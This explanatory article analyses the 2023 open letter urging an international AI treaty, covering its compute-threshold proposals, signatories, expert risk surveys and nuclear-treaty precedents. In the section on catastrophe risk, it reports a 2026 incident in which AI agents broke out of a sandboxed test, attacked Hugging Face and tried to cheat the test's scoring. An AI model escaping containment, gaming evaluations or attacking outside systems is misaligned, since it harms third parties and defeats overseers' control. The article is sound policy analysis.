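# The 2023 open letter for an international AI treaty and the treaty elements it proposed

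## What the letter said and when it appeared

A small group led by the British forecaster Tolga Bilge launched "Urging an International AI Treaty: An Open Letter", a public appeal to the world's governments, at the end of October 2023. The signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked states to develop and ratify a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They suggested four core components: thresholds on the computing power used to train AI models, a joint laboratory for AI safety, access to safe models, and a commission to monitor compliance. The letter only outlines a treaty, but Bilge was also the lead author of a draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC).

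The letter launched on the eve of the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its date varies by copy. The group's press release, PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), has a London dateline of 30 October. Loppukilpailija (2023), in *Urging an International AI Treaty*, posted an abridged version on the discussion forum LessWrong on 1 November. The press release already names a dozen prominent signatories, so signatures had clearly come in before it went out. The Future of Life Institute's *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, the nonprofit's newsletter from the week of the summit, describes the letter as already "circulating".

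### The opening call

The signatories begin with three kinds of risk they call "potentially catastrophic", including misuse and loss of control. In misuse, the simplest kind, a person or group uses an AI system to do deliberate harm, for instance in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon. In loss of control, a system pursues goals its operators did not intend, and they can no longer stop it.

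Systemic risk is the vaguest of the three terms. It usually covers harm that arises from how a society or market comes to rely on AI, without anyone intending harm or any AI system disobeying instructions. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that fits. As AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may feel compelled to deploy them widely and cut back on expensive human checking, because those that keep the checks lose to competitors that drop them. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they give AI systems a great deal of control.

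The letter proposes the "development and ratification" of an international treaty, a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Diplomats first negotiate a text. Governments then sign it to show that they intend to join. Signing does not yet bind them to the treaty's terms, but in the meantime they must refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. A state then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. The treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met.

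The conditions for entry into force can determine whether and when a treaty takes effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states, opened for signature in 1996 and was still not in force when Bilge's group launched its letter in 2023. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, so a global rule on AI would need at least every state that hosts very large data centers to join.

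The signatories say the treaty's central aim should be to "prevent the unchecked escalation of the capabilities of AI systems while preserving ...". The treaty would therefore regulate what AI systems are able to do, whereas most existing law deals with how people use them. The word "unchecked" allows for capabilities to keep growing under some form of check, so the aim is not to halt AI development altogether.

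Bilge's group asked for a permanent legal instrument, unlike two earlier appeals of 2023 that TIME recounts. In March, tens of thousands of people signed a call for laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" but proposed no measures.

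### The four components

The list of components is brief enough to give almost entire:

- **Global Compute Thresholds.** Thresholds for the training compute of any single AI model, upheld internationally, together with a procedure for bringing them down as algorithms improve.
- **CERN for AI Safety.** A collaborative laboratory that pools resources, expertise and knowledge for AI safety, and that also serves as a cooperative platform for safe AI development and safety research.
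- **Safe APIs.** Access to safe AI models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits, in order to reduce the incentives for a dangerous race.
- **Compliance Commission.** An international commission responsible for monitoring whether parties comply with the treaty.

The first item rests on a technical quantity. Training is the process that produces an AI model: a computer runs through a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in that process, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip. The two are easy to confuse because the abbreviations look alike.)

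For the language models of the time, engineers used a rule of thumb to estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that developers split the training text into. The factor 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need some 380 years, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need two weeks. Training on this scale takes a large building full of specialized hardware, which is a good part of why people who want to regulate AI choose to measure compute.

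The first component includes a procedure for lowering the thresholds because developers keep improving their algorithms to get the same capability out of less training compute. A fixed threshold would quickly become less effective, permitting more capable models every year. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a later version of the paper by Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors, published in *Science* in May 2024, reported that training algorithms had been getting 2.5 times more efficient each year.

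The letter gives no number for this component and does not specify what happens when a developer reaches a threshold. The developer could have to report it, prove that the model is safe, or stop, and each rule would make for a very different treaty. By contrast, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty from the AI company Conjecture that appeared in November 2023, explicitly makes a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute its main provision.

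The second component is named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. Under the letter's wording, the joint laboratory would do both safety research and safe AI development, so it would presumably build AI systems as well as study them.

The third component refers to APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send requests to another. A user of an AI model's API gets the model's answers over a network while the model stays on the provider's computers. The signatories seem to reason that a country or company with good access to a capable model has less need to race to build its own. The limits on those models are "estimated" safe limits, and the component does not specify who would estimate them.

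The fourth component is a single line about monitoring. It mentions neither inspections nor penalties.

The signatories cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They close by asking for a working group, with broad international support, to write a blueprint for the treaty. This is a much smaller request to make of a government than ratification, and it comes before the first of the stages above because diplomats need a text before they can negotiate.

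### The press release of 30 October

Many people will have learned of the proposal from the press release, which describes a somewhat different treaty. The release lists three of the letter's four components and omits safe-model access. It says the treaty should have "several core components, including" these three, so it does not strictly contradict the letter. But the missing component is the one that most obviously benefits countries with no leading AI developer of their own. It is also the provision that would most directly serve one of the treaty's aims as stated in the release, "To ensure the benefits of AI for all".

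The PRWeb release replaces the letter's first component, thresholds on training compute, with "globally established limits on the amount of computation that can be used". This changes the meaning, because a threshold is a point at which some rule starts to apply, while a limit on what developers can use is a compute cap that forbids training beyond it. The release also omits the procedure for lowering the figure over time, so it sounds stricter than the letter at signing but laxer in later years.

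In the same release, Bengio says he wants governments to agree that companies whose systems go "beyond some level of computational capability should be demonstrably safe". This would put the burden of proof on developers and allow those who met it to train above the threshold, so it is neither a cap nor just a duty to report. The press release therefore contains two incompatible readings of the compute component, and the letter's looser word probably allowed people who held either one to sign.

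Two other differences are smaller. The joint laboratory becomes an effort to pool resources "in the service of AI safety", without the clause about a platform for safe AI development. The comparison with the IAEA applies specifically to the compliance commission, which would have a similar role.

According to the release, which went out two days before the summit opened, the organizers wanted the working group set up at the summit itself. Where the two texts differ, the letter is the better guide to what people signed, and the release to what the organizers hoped would happen that week.

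### What the summit was for

The letter's signatories were asking a lot of a two-day meeting. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an official introduction to the event, describes a narrow program, with a "small and focused discussion" among around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The subject was "frontier AI", which the government defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus a few specialized systems that might be equally dangerous.

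The hosts had five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, a "forward process" for international collaboration, measures that individual organizations should take, areas for joint safety research, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. They had published these on 4 September, as the UK government recorded in the chair's statement on the summit, and had begun talks with other countries around the same time. None of the five mentions a treaty. The second left the most room for one because it included "how best to support national and international frameworks", and a government could have proposed a working group under that objective.

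The letter and the summit overlapped on two of the three risks. The UK government focused the summit on misuse and loss of control, and left wider societal risks, including misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, to other international processes and each country's domestic policy. Whether this excluded the letter's systemic risks depends on how one defines the term, which is loose, but most of what people usually mean by it fell outside the summit's focus. At Bletchley, governments agreed on a declaration rather than a treaty.

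### Two other texts from the same days

The treaty letter is easy to confuse with two other documents that well-known AI scientists released just before the summit, and Bengio's name is on all three.

The first is the paper by Bengio and colleagues, which 24 experts released on 24 October. Press coverage caused much of the confusion. The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) presented it as an open letter, and the Reuters story *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (Mukherjee, 2023) also called it a letter. TIME made the same mistake and corrected it the same day. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), written by university colleagues of the co-authors, calls it a "consensus paper".

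Its best-known demand is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Most of its other proposals are for national regulators: a register of models, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, monitoring of supercomputers, and access to advanced systems before release. The paper also recommends that governments be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable future models. It does not propose a treaty, and the closest it comes is a remark that national institutions need the ability to "facilitate international agreements and partnerships". TIME judged that the paper's recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. If so, the treaty letter went further than what specialists broadly agreed on at the time, or at least further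 than this group of them was willing to go in print.

The second document came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists earlier in October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The participants published their joint statement in English and Chinese on 31 October. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* (2023) catalogs it under that name. IDAIS stands for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series that began with this meeting. The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

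The Ditchley group also wanted thresholds. It recommended mandatory registration for models above a certain *capability* threshold, including open-source copies, whereas the treaty letter measures training compute. Capability is the main concern in this debate, but a regulator can test it only once a model exists, while training compute can be counted beforehand. The group also recommended red lines. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that their models would not cross these lines. These requirements are stricter and more specific than any of the letter's four components. Yet the scientists placed registration under domestic regulation, and internationally they asked only that states work to create an "international coordination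 process".

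## Who organized the letter and who signed it

The letter grew out of forecasting work that Bilge and other members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, had been doing as volunteers. Earlier in 2023, Bilge asked for funding on Manifund, a website where donors give small grants to charitable projects, so that the work could continue.

Samotsvety's members put probabilities on world events and publish their track record. In 2022, they estimated a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. They also guessed that a person who stayed in London for the next one to three months would lose between 2 and 300 hours of life on average, and warned that other methods would give different answers.

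They then tried the same approach on AI policy, using conditional forecasts. A forecaster estimates how likely an outcome is if governments adopt a policy, and again if they don't. The difference between the two estimates is an imperfect measure of the policy's effect, because a world in which governments sign a strict AI treaty probably differs from ours in other ways too. The group looked at the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in March, and at a treaty, presumably an early version of TAISC, that would ban large training runs and dismantle large clusters of AI chips.

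### The budget and the risks

The budget on the Manifund page adds up to $9,000:

- $2,000 for a web developer
- $1,000 for a year of web hosting
- $2,000 to pay the forecasters for work they had already done
- $2,000 for their next project
- $2,000 for work on the treaty by Bilge and others

Bilge had never received a grant, and he earned about $1,000 a month from other forecasting groups.

Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, thought a published forecast of a treaty's effects could be very helpful. He was more skeptical about the open letter, and expected its impact to be "~nil" unless Bilge worked with other people in AI governance. Bilge agreed, and said his group was already looking for such partners and wouldn't publish without significant support from people in AI safety and governance.

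Marcus Abramovitch, a donor who backed the project, wrote about the forecasts but didn't mention the letter. He liked that someone was trying to quantify the effects of AI policies, and he thought the grant was very cheap for what it could accomplish. But he wondered how much forecasters could add on such questions beyond guesses with numbers attached to make them look credible. The funders seem to have seen the letter as a side project.

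Bilge's group named two ways the project could do harm by succeeding. Their campaign might speed up the arrival of a weak treaty, which would make a strong one harder to get. Or governments might agree to a strong treaty, and people with bad motives or incentives might capture the institutions it set up. The most likely failure on their list was that the project "doesn't get a lot of traction".

The first worry, about a weak start, is reasonable, but history has examples on both sides. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They went on testing underground, public alarm faded, and diplomats didn't finish the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, by contrast, began with a partial cut in the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and within a few years its parties had tightened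 this into a full phase-out. One relevant difference is that the Montreal Protocol had a procedure for reviewing and adjusting its own limits. The letter's compute component would similarly lower its thresholds over time, which at least partly addresses the danger of a weak start. The letter offers no protection against capture, and it doesn't specify who would run the joint laboratory or the compliance commission, or how member states could remove them.

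### The team

The organizers listed five people in the PRWeb release. Bilge led the initiative while a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen in Norway. He was also a "superforecaster", a term for people who rank among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Eli Lifland was a co-founder of Samotsvety. Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect, and Molly Hickman, a data scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute, had both contributed to Samotsvety's work on AI risk in 2022. Siméon Campos had co-founded SaferAI, a risk management organization that was helping to write technical standards for AI in the European Union. The Manifund page also names Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez as people who would help to spread the results.

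Going by these descriptions, none of the five had a background in diplomacy or international law. This may help explain why the letter covers inspections and breaches in much less detail than what the treaty should achieve. Their lack of such a background doesn't count against their case for a treaty, which rests more on claims about AI than on claims about law.

On his social media profile, Bilge (2025) describes himself as an AI policy researcher at ControlAI, a campaign group, and still lists the websites of both the letter and TAISC. In September 2025 he shared the launch of a campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI's founder and chief executive is Andrea Miotti. He and Bilge were lead authors on competing draft treaties in 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which announces a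 2025 review of AI treaty proposals, includes thanks to Bilge for his insights.

Lifland became better known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that he wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others in 2025. Campos continued to run SaferAI and signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI. Miotti also signed it, as did Connor Leahy and Luke Muehlhauser, who had both signed the treaty letter.

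### The prominent signatories

The press release lists twelve "highly notable" signatories. It presents Bengio as the most cited computer scientist of all time, Yi Zeng as the leading expert on AI safety and governance in China, and the whole group as a "historic coalition". Bilge's group wrote the release to get attention, and Bilge was its press contact, so these descriptions are promotional and less useful than the signatories' job titles.

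Four of the twelve are best described as academics or independent experts on AI. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Bart Selman was a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had testified in the US Senate alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Eleanor "Nell" Watson was president of the European Responsible AI Office. Their support shows that the idea of a treaty had serious backing near the top of the field, but not what most researchers thought, because the organizers sought people who agreed with them. Experts on AI also don't necessarily know which treaties states will sign or keep.

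Zeng is the only Chinese expert among the twelve. He's a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who led the team behind the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, and he had recently briefed the UN Security Council. His signature is some evidence against the view that only Westerners worry about these risks, but very weak evidence about what the Chinese government would accept, because he signed as an individual. The Ditchley Park statement is better evidence of support among Chinese scientists, though the scientists there didn't ask for a treaty. Two of that meeting's four conveners were Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, lists Zeng among the participants in the wider series of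 meetings.

Four signatories had ties to AI companies. Victoria Krakovna was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar had left a similar post there. Muehlhauser sat on the board of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Leahy ran Conjecture, a much smaller company that described its work as AI safety. Only Leahy could plausibly commit his company to anything. The signatures of Krakovna and Muehlhauser show that some people inside the leading developers wanted outside limits on their industry, but not that Google or Anthropic would accept them. The 2025 list of signatories gives Muehlhauser's title as program director for AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, so he may have been speaking more as a funder of policy work than as someone from the industry.

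The two campaigners are Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as did Krakovna. A quarter of the twelve come from this one nonprofit, so the coalition is narrower than its list of job titles suggests. Bengio and Leahy had already signed the March pause letter, according to *FLI open letter*, a forum post from the time.

The last of the twelve is Geoffrey Odlum, a former US diplomat who worked on nuclear nonproliferation treaties and was a director at the National Security Council. He's the only one with experience with such treaties, so his view that an AI treaty is feasible deserves some weight. As a former official, though, he couldn't speak for the US government.

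None of the twelve signed on behalf of an institution. Three co-founders of the Future of Life Institute signed, for example, but the institute gave the letter only one sentence in its newsletter. It devoted more space to its own joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice, which asked American lawmakers to license AI in tiers. Chen had advised Bilge to work with other players in AI governance. Bilge found individual supporters, but the press release names no partner organizations.

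The organizers also emphasized that "several" signatories sat on the UN's new advisory body on AI or had invitations to the Bletchley summit. Tallinn and Zeng were both members of the 39-person UN body, and Tegmark and Leahy were going to Bletchley. This gave the letter's supporters a chance to raise a treaty in both places, but it didn't mean that the UN body or the summit endorsed one.

### How many people signed

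The press release does not give the total number of signatures, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter mentions only signatures from "a number of leading AI experts". The March pause letter received more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), a press release from that September.

Anyone can add a name to a typical open letter online, and according to the forum post about the pause letter, its organizers hadn't protected it well enough against false names. Large signature totals mostly reflect publicity, and Bilge's group had a budget of only $9,000. For a request to governments, a dozen relevant experts probably matter more than thousands of extra names.

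### Geoffrey Hinton and the May statement

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, isn't among the treaty letter's twelve prominent signatories. He almost certainly hadn't signed by 30 October, because organizers who introduced Bengio as a "godfather of AI" would hardly have left out the other scientist journalists most often call by that name. Readers could easily assume he signed, since he co-wrote the paper that Bengio and colleagues released on 24 October. He is also the first signatory of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the short May 2023 text on the risk of extinction, which the treaty letter refers to.

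The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the May statement, as did executives from Microsoft. None of them is on the treaty letter's list of signatories. This is not surprising, since the May statement asked nothing specific of anyone, whereas a treaty with compute thresholds could have restricted these companies' next models. The difference suggests that there was much wider agreement about the danger than about the remedy.

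### What the signatories agreed on

Seven people, including Bilge, gave statements for the press release. All seven had endorsed the same four treaty components, but they emphasized very different things.

Only Bengio mentioned computation. Besides his condition that large systems be "demonstrably safe", he wanted governments to agree that research on safety and ethical concerns is urgent. Marcus began with "No letter is perfect" and then praised the proposal for a joint laboratory, an idea he had been promoting since 2017, because without deep international collaboration we may never get AI we can trust. This is an argument for building AI better, and someone could accept it while rejecting any limit on training compute.

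Odlum cited the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as proof that states can set "enforceable and verifiable global rules" for dangerous technologies, and claimed that only political will was missing. The nuclear and chemical treaties support him on verification because they have international inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining it.

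The others were less specific. Selman worried that companies have strong commercial incentives to release more capable systems before anyone understands the risks, and he wanted countries to agree on how to "control and manage" those risks. He also made the strong claim, in October 2023, that ChatGPT already surpassed most humans in reasoning and decision-making. Watson called for strong new international institutions and "common sense rules". Zeng asked for a global consensus, starting with the major AI powers and leading researchers and companies. He also wanted them to share how to develop AI safely, "leaving no one behind", which comes closest to the letter's promise of benefits for all. Bilge wanted the United States and China to set aside their differences and work on regulations to address these problems.

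None of the seven asked for a compute cap or mentioned access to safe models, and only Odlum brought up verification. Another supporter's blog post, *Why I signed the AI Treaty Open Letter*, doesn't discuss any of the four components. Its author thinks society should take well-informed risks with advanced AI to gain its benefits, provided that "common sense safeguards" are in place.

The signatories most clearly agreed that advanced AI poses risks no country can manage alone, and that governments, including the major powers, should therefore negotiate international rules for it. Signing the May statement had not committed the heads of the largest AI companies to that position. But the signatories' agreement was only that negotiations should start. The hardest question for negotiators was whether a developer that reaches the compute threshold must stop or may continue once it has shown that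 its system is safe. Bengio had answered that question, but most of the other signatories had not.

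## The argument for a treaty, premise by premise

The signatories never set out their case as a formal argument. Put into steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The danger grows as AI systems become more capable, unless something checks them.
3. No state can contain the danger alone.
4. States have contained comparable dangers by treaty.
5. They should therefore negotiate a treaty on AI now.

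The fourth premise is the weakest, at least as the organizers stated it. The first has better support, although the statistic the signatories cite for it is slightly wrong.

### The chance of a catastrophe

According to the letter, "half of AI researchers estimate more than a 10% chance" that AI will lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses (a 17% response rate), some of them partial.

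The group first asked people to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This wording had come to seem ambiguous, so Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", each given to a random subset of respondents (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace, 2022). Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated all three questions a year later and added a fourth, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

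| Probability of | 2022: median, mean (answers) | 2023: median, mean (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5%, 14% (559) | 5%, 9% (2,704) |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |

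The control question is narrower than the general one above it, so its median should not be higher. Grace thinks it was probably higher because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad effect, and 25% gave it no chance at all. Rounding 48% to "half" is fair, but "more than 10%" is wrong because the 48% includes everyone who answered exactly 10%, a popular round number. The control question doesn't support the claim either, because if the median is 10%, at most half of the respondents can have answered higher. The mistake is easy to make, and Grace and her co-authors made it in 2024, when they wrote "greater than 10%" about a chart of people who answered 10% or more.

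An accurate version of the claim would still be alarming. About half of the machine learning researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outdo people at everything.

Results from later surveys moved in both directions. In fall 2023, around the time of the letter, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers at six publication venues, 15% of those they contacted. The share who gave an extremely bad effect at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, though on the questions about extinction it was between 41% and 51%. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports a 10% response rate and 1,580 people in the analysis. The median on the general extinction question had doubled to 10%. Across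 the three extinction questions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. The letter's claim has therefore become roughly true, if one reads "more than" as "at least".

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's method, makes a good case that worried people were not more likely to respond. The invitations didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of such machines gave the same median, 5%.

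The numbers are harder to interpret. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116, although the two sound nearly identical. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and others, in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the middle half of answers in the latest survey runs from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

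Hanania is right that there is no consensus on the probability of catastrophe, but the first premise doesn't depend on one. Even a 1% chance is far more than regulators would accept for a nuclear plant accident, which would kill far fewer people. The surveys are good evidence that many well-informed people can't rule out a catastrophe, but not of how likely one is.

Other critics object to the focus on extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Taylor (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,370 technologists and academics signed a letter in July 2023 rejecting the idea of "evil robot overlords". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute,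 a research group critical of the industry, objects that nobody can prove or disprove such predictions.

Khlaaf's objection works against precise forecasts of extinction, but the claim that AI systems could escape control has since become testable. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. The incident was far from extinction, but it was a loss of control, which the signatories could describe only as a possibility in 2023.

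Insiders have also grown more worried. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

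### Capability and use

The treaty's central aim, to prevent an "unchecked escalation" of capabilities, depends on the second premise. A model that can't design a pathogen can't help a terrorist design one, and such abilities have been rising. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute assessed whether AI systems can write feasible laboratory protocols involving dangerous pathogens. On a ten-point scale, scores in bacteriology and virology passed a set threshold of five during 2025, and bacteriology was close to nine by 2026.

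Still, harm depends heavily on what people do with a system. A crude model can do more damage if an army lets it pick targets than a far more capable one in a sealed test environment. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, made a related point when he told Scripps News that a design for a virus is not the same as a virus, and that one wrong step in assembling it can ruin the whole thing. On this view, governments should regulate deployment and use, as they do with most products. Some of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expect them to do so. The 2025 call for AI red lines combined the two approaches. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI and certain behaviors of AI systems, such as copying themselves without human involvement, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global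 AI Red Lines by 2026*.

Experts seem divided. NDTV Profit reports that 272 of them put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% from AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities and 21% from cyberattacks and weapons development with AI. The panel appears to be the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where almost half the members listed AI systems with conflicting goals as an area of expertise, so it probably leans toward the letter's position.

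Loss of control also does not follow from capability alone. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 82% of respondents thought that leading systems in 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. But "take actions to attain power" was the only one of the survey's eleven listed traits that respondents rated less likely than not.

The best reply is that rules on use come too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so a rule about what customers may do with a product would not have stopped them. Someone who steals a model won't obey such rules either. The second premise therefore holds for loss of control and for the worst kinds of misuse, where capability is necessary but not sufficient. It's much weaker for systemic risk, because companies can become dangerously dependent on ordinary AI systems, and a limit on training would do little to prevent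 that.

### The race, and what one country can do

Suppose two developers, one American and one Chinese, each choose between being careful and hurrying. Each gets 3 points if both are careful and 2 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, a developer scores one point more by hurrying (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). So both hurry and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise, but a treaty with monitoring and penalties might.

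These numbers leave out the catastrophe, though. If a reckless developer also endangers its own country, the payoff for hurrying alone might drop from 4 to 2.5. Each side then does better by being careful, as long as the other is careful too. They would still need a way to check on each other, but penalties would matter less. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop on their own.

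One argument for starting with national rules is that the United States and China are the two main centers of AI development, so either government could restrain a large share of it without foreign agreement. National law also works faster than diplomacy, and courts can punish companies that break it. The American public may be open to this. In an AI Policy Institute poll described in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, 65% said that US companies should pace AI development if China doesn't agree to a common speed.

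A single country can't stop developers elsewhere from catching up, however, and the closer they come, the harder it is to defend strict rules at home. An engineered virus or a runaway system would also cross borders. The premise is sound if one adds "for long", since one state could contain much of the danger for a while, but probably not permanently. This is no reason to delay national rules until a treaty exists. The United States banned most aerosol sprays that used ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and national rules on AI could likewise prepare the way for a treaty.

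### The nuclear precedent

The organizers supported the fourth premise with the example of cooperation on nuclear non-proliferation. In the PRWeb release, they claimed that humanity has shown "remarkable unity when faced with global threats". The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons but required them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

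The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2023, when Bilge's group launched its letter, nine had them, and almost every country in the world had joined the treaty. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. The treaty isn't the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since allies such as Japan and West Germany also had American protection.

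The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has serious gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The same clause would be riskier in an AI treaty, because a developer with enough chips can finish a very large training run in less than three months.

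The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to restrain the leading nuclear powers. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, and about 70,000 by 1986. The treaty's main achievement was to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas an AI treaty would have to hold back the leaders. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. They eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites, but the United States left that treaty in 2019.

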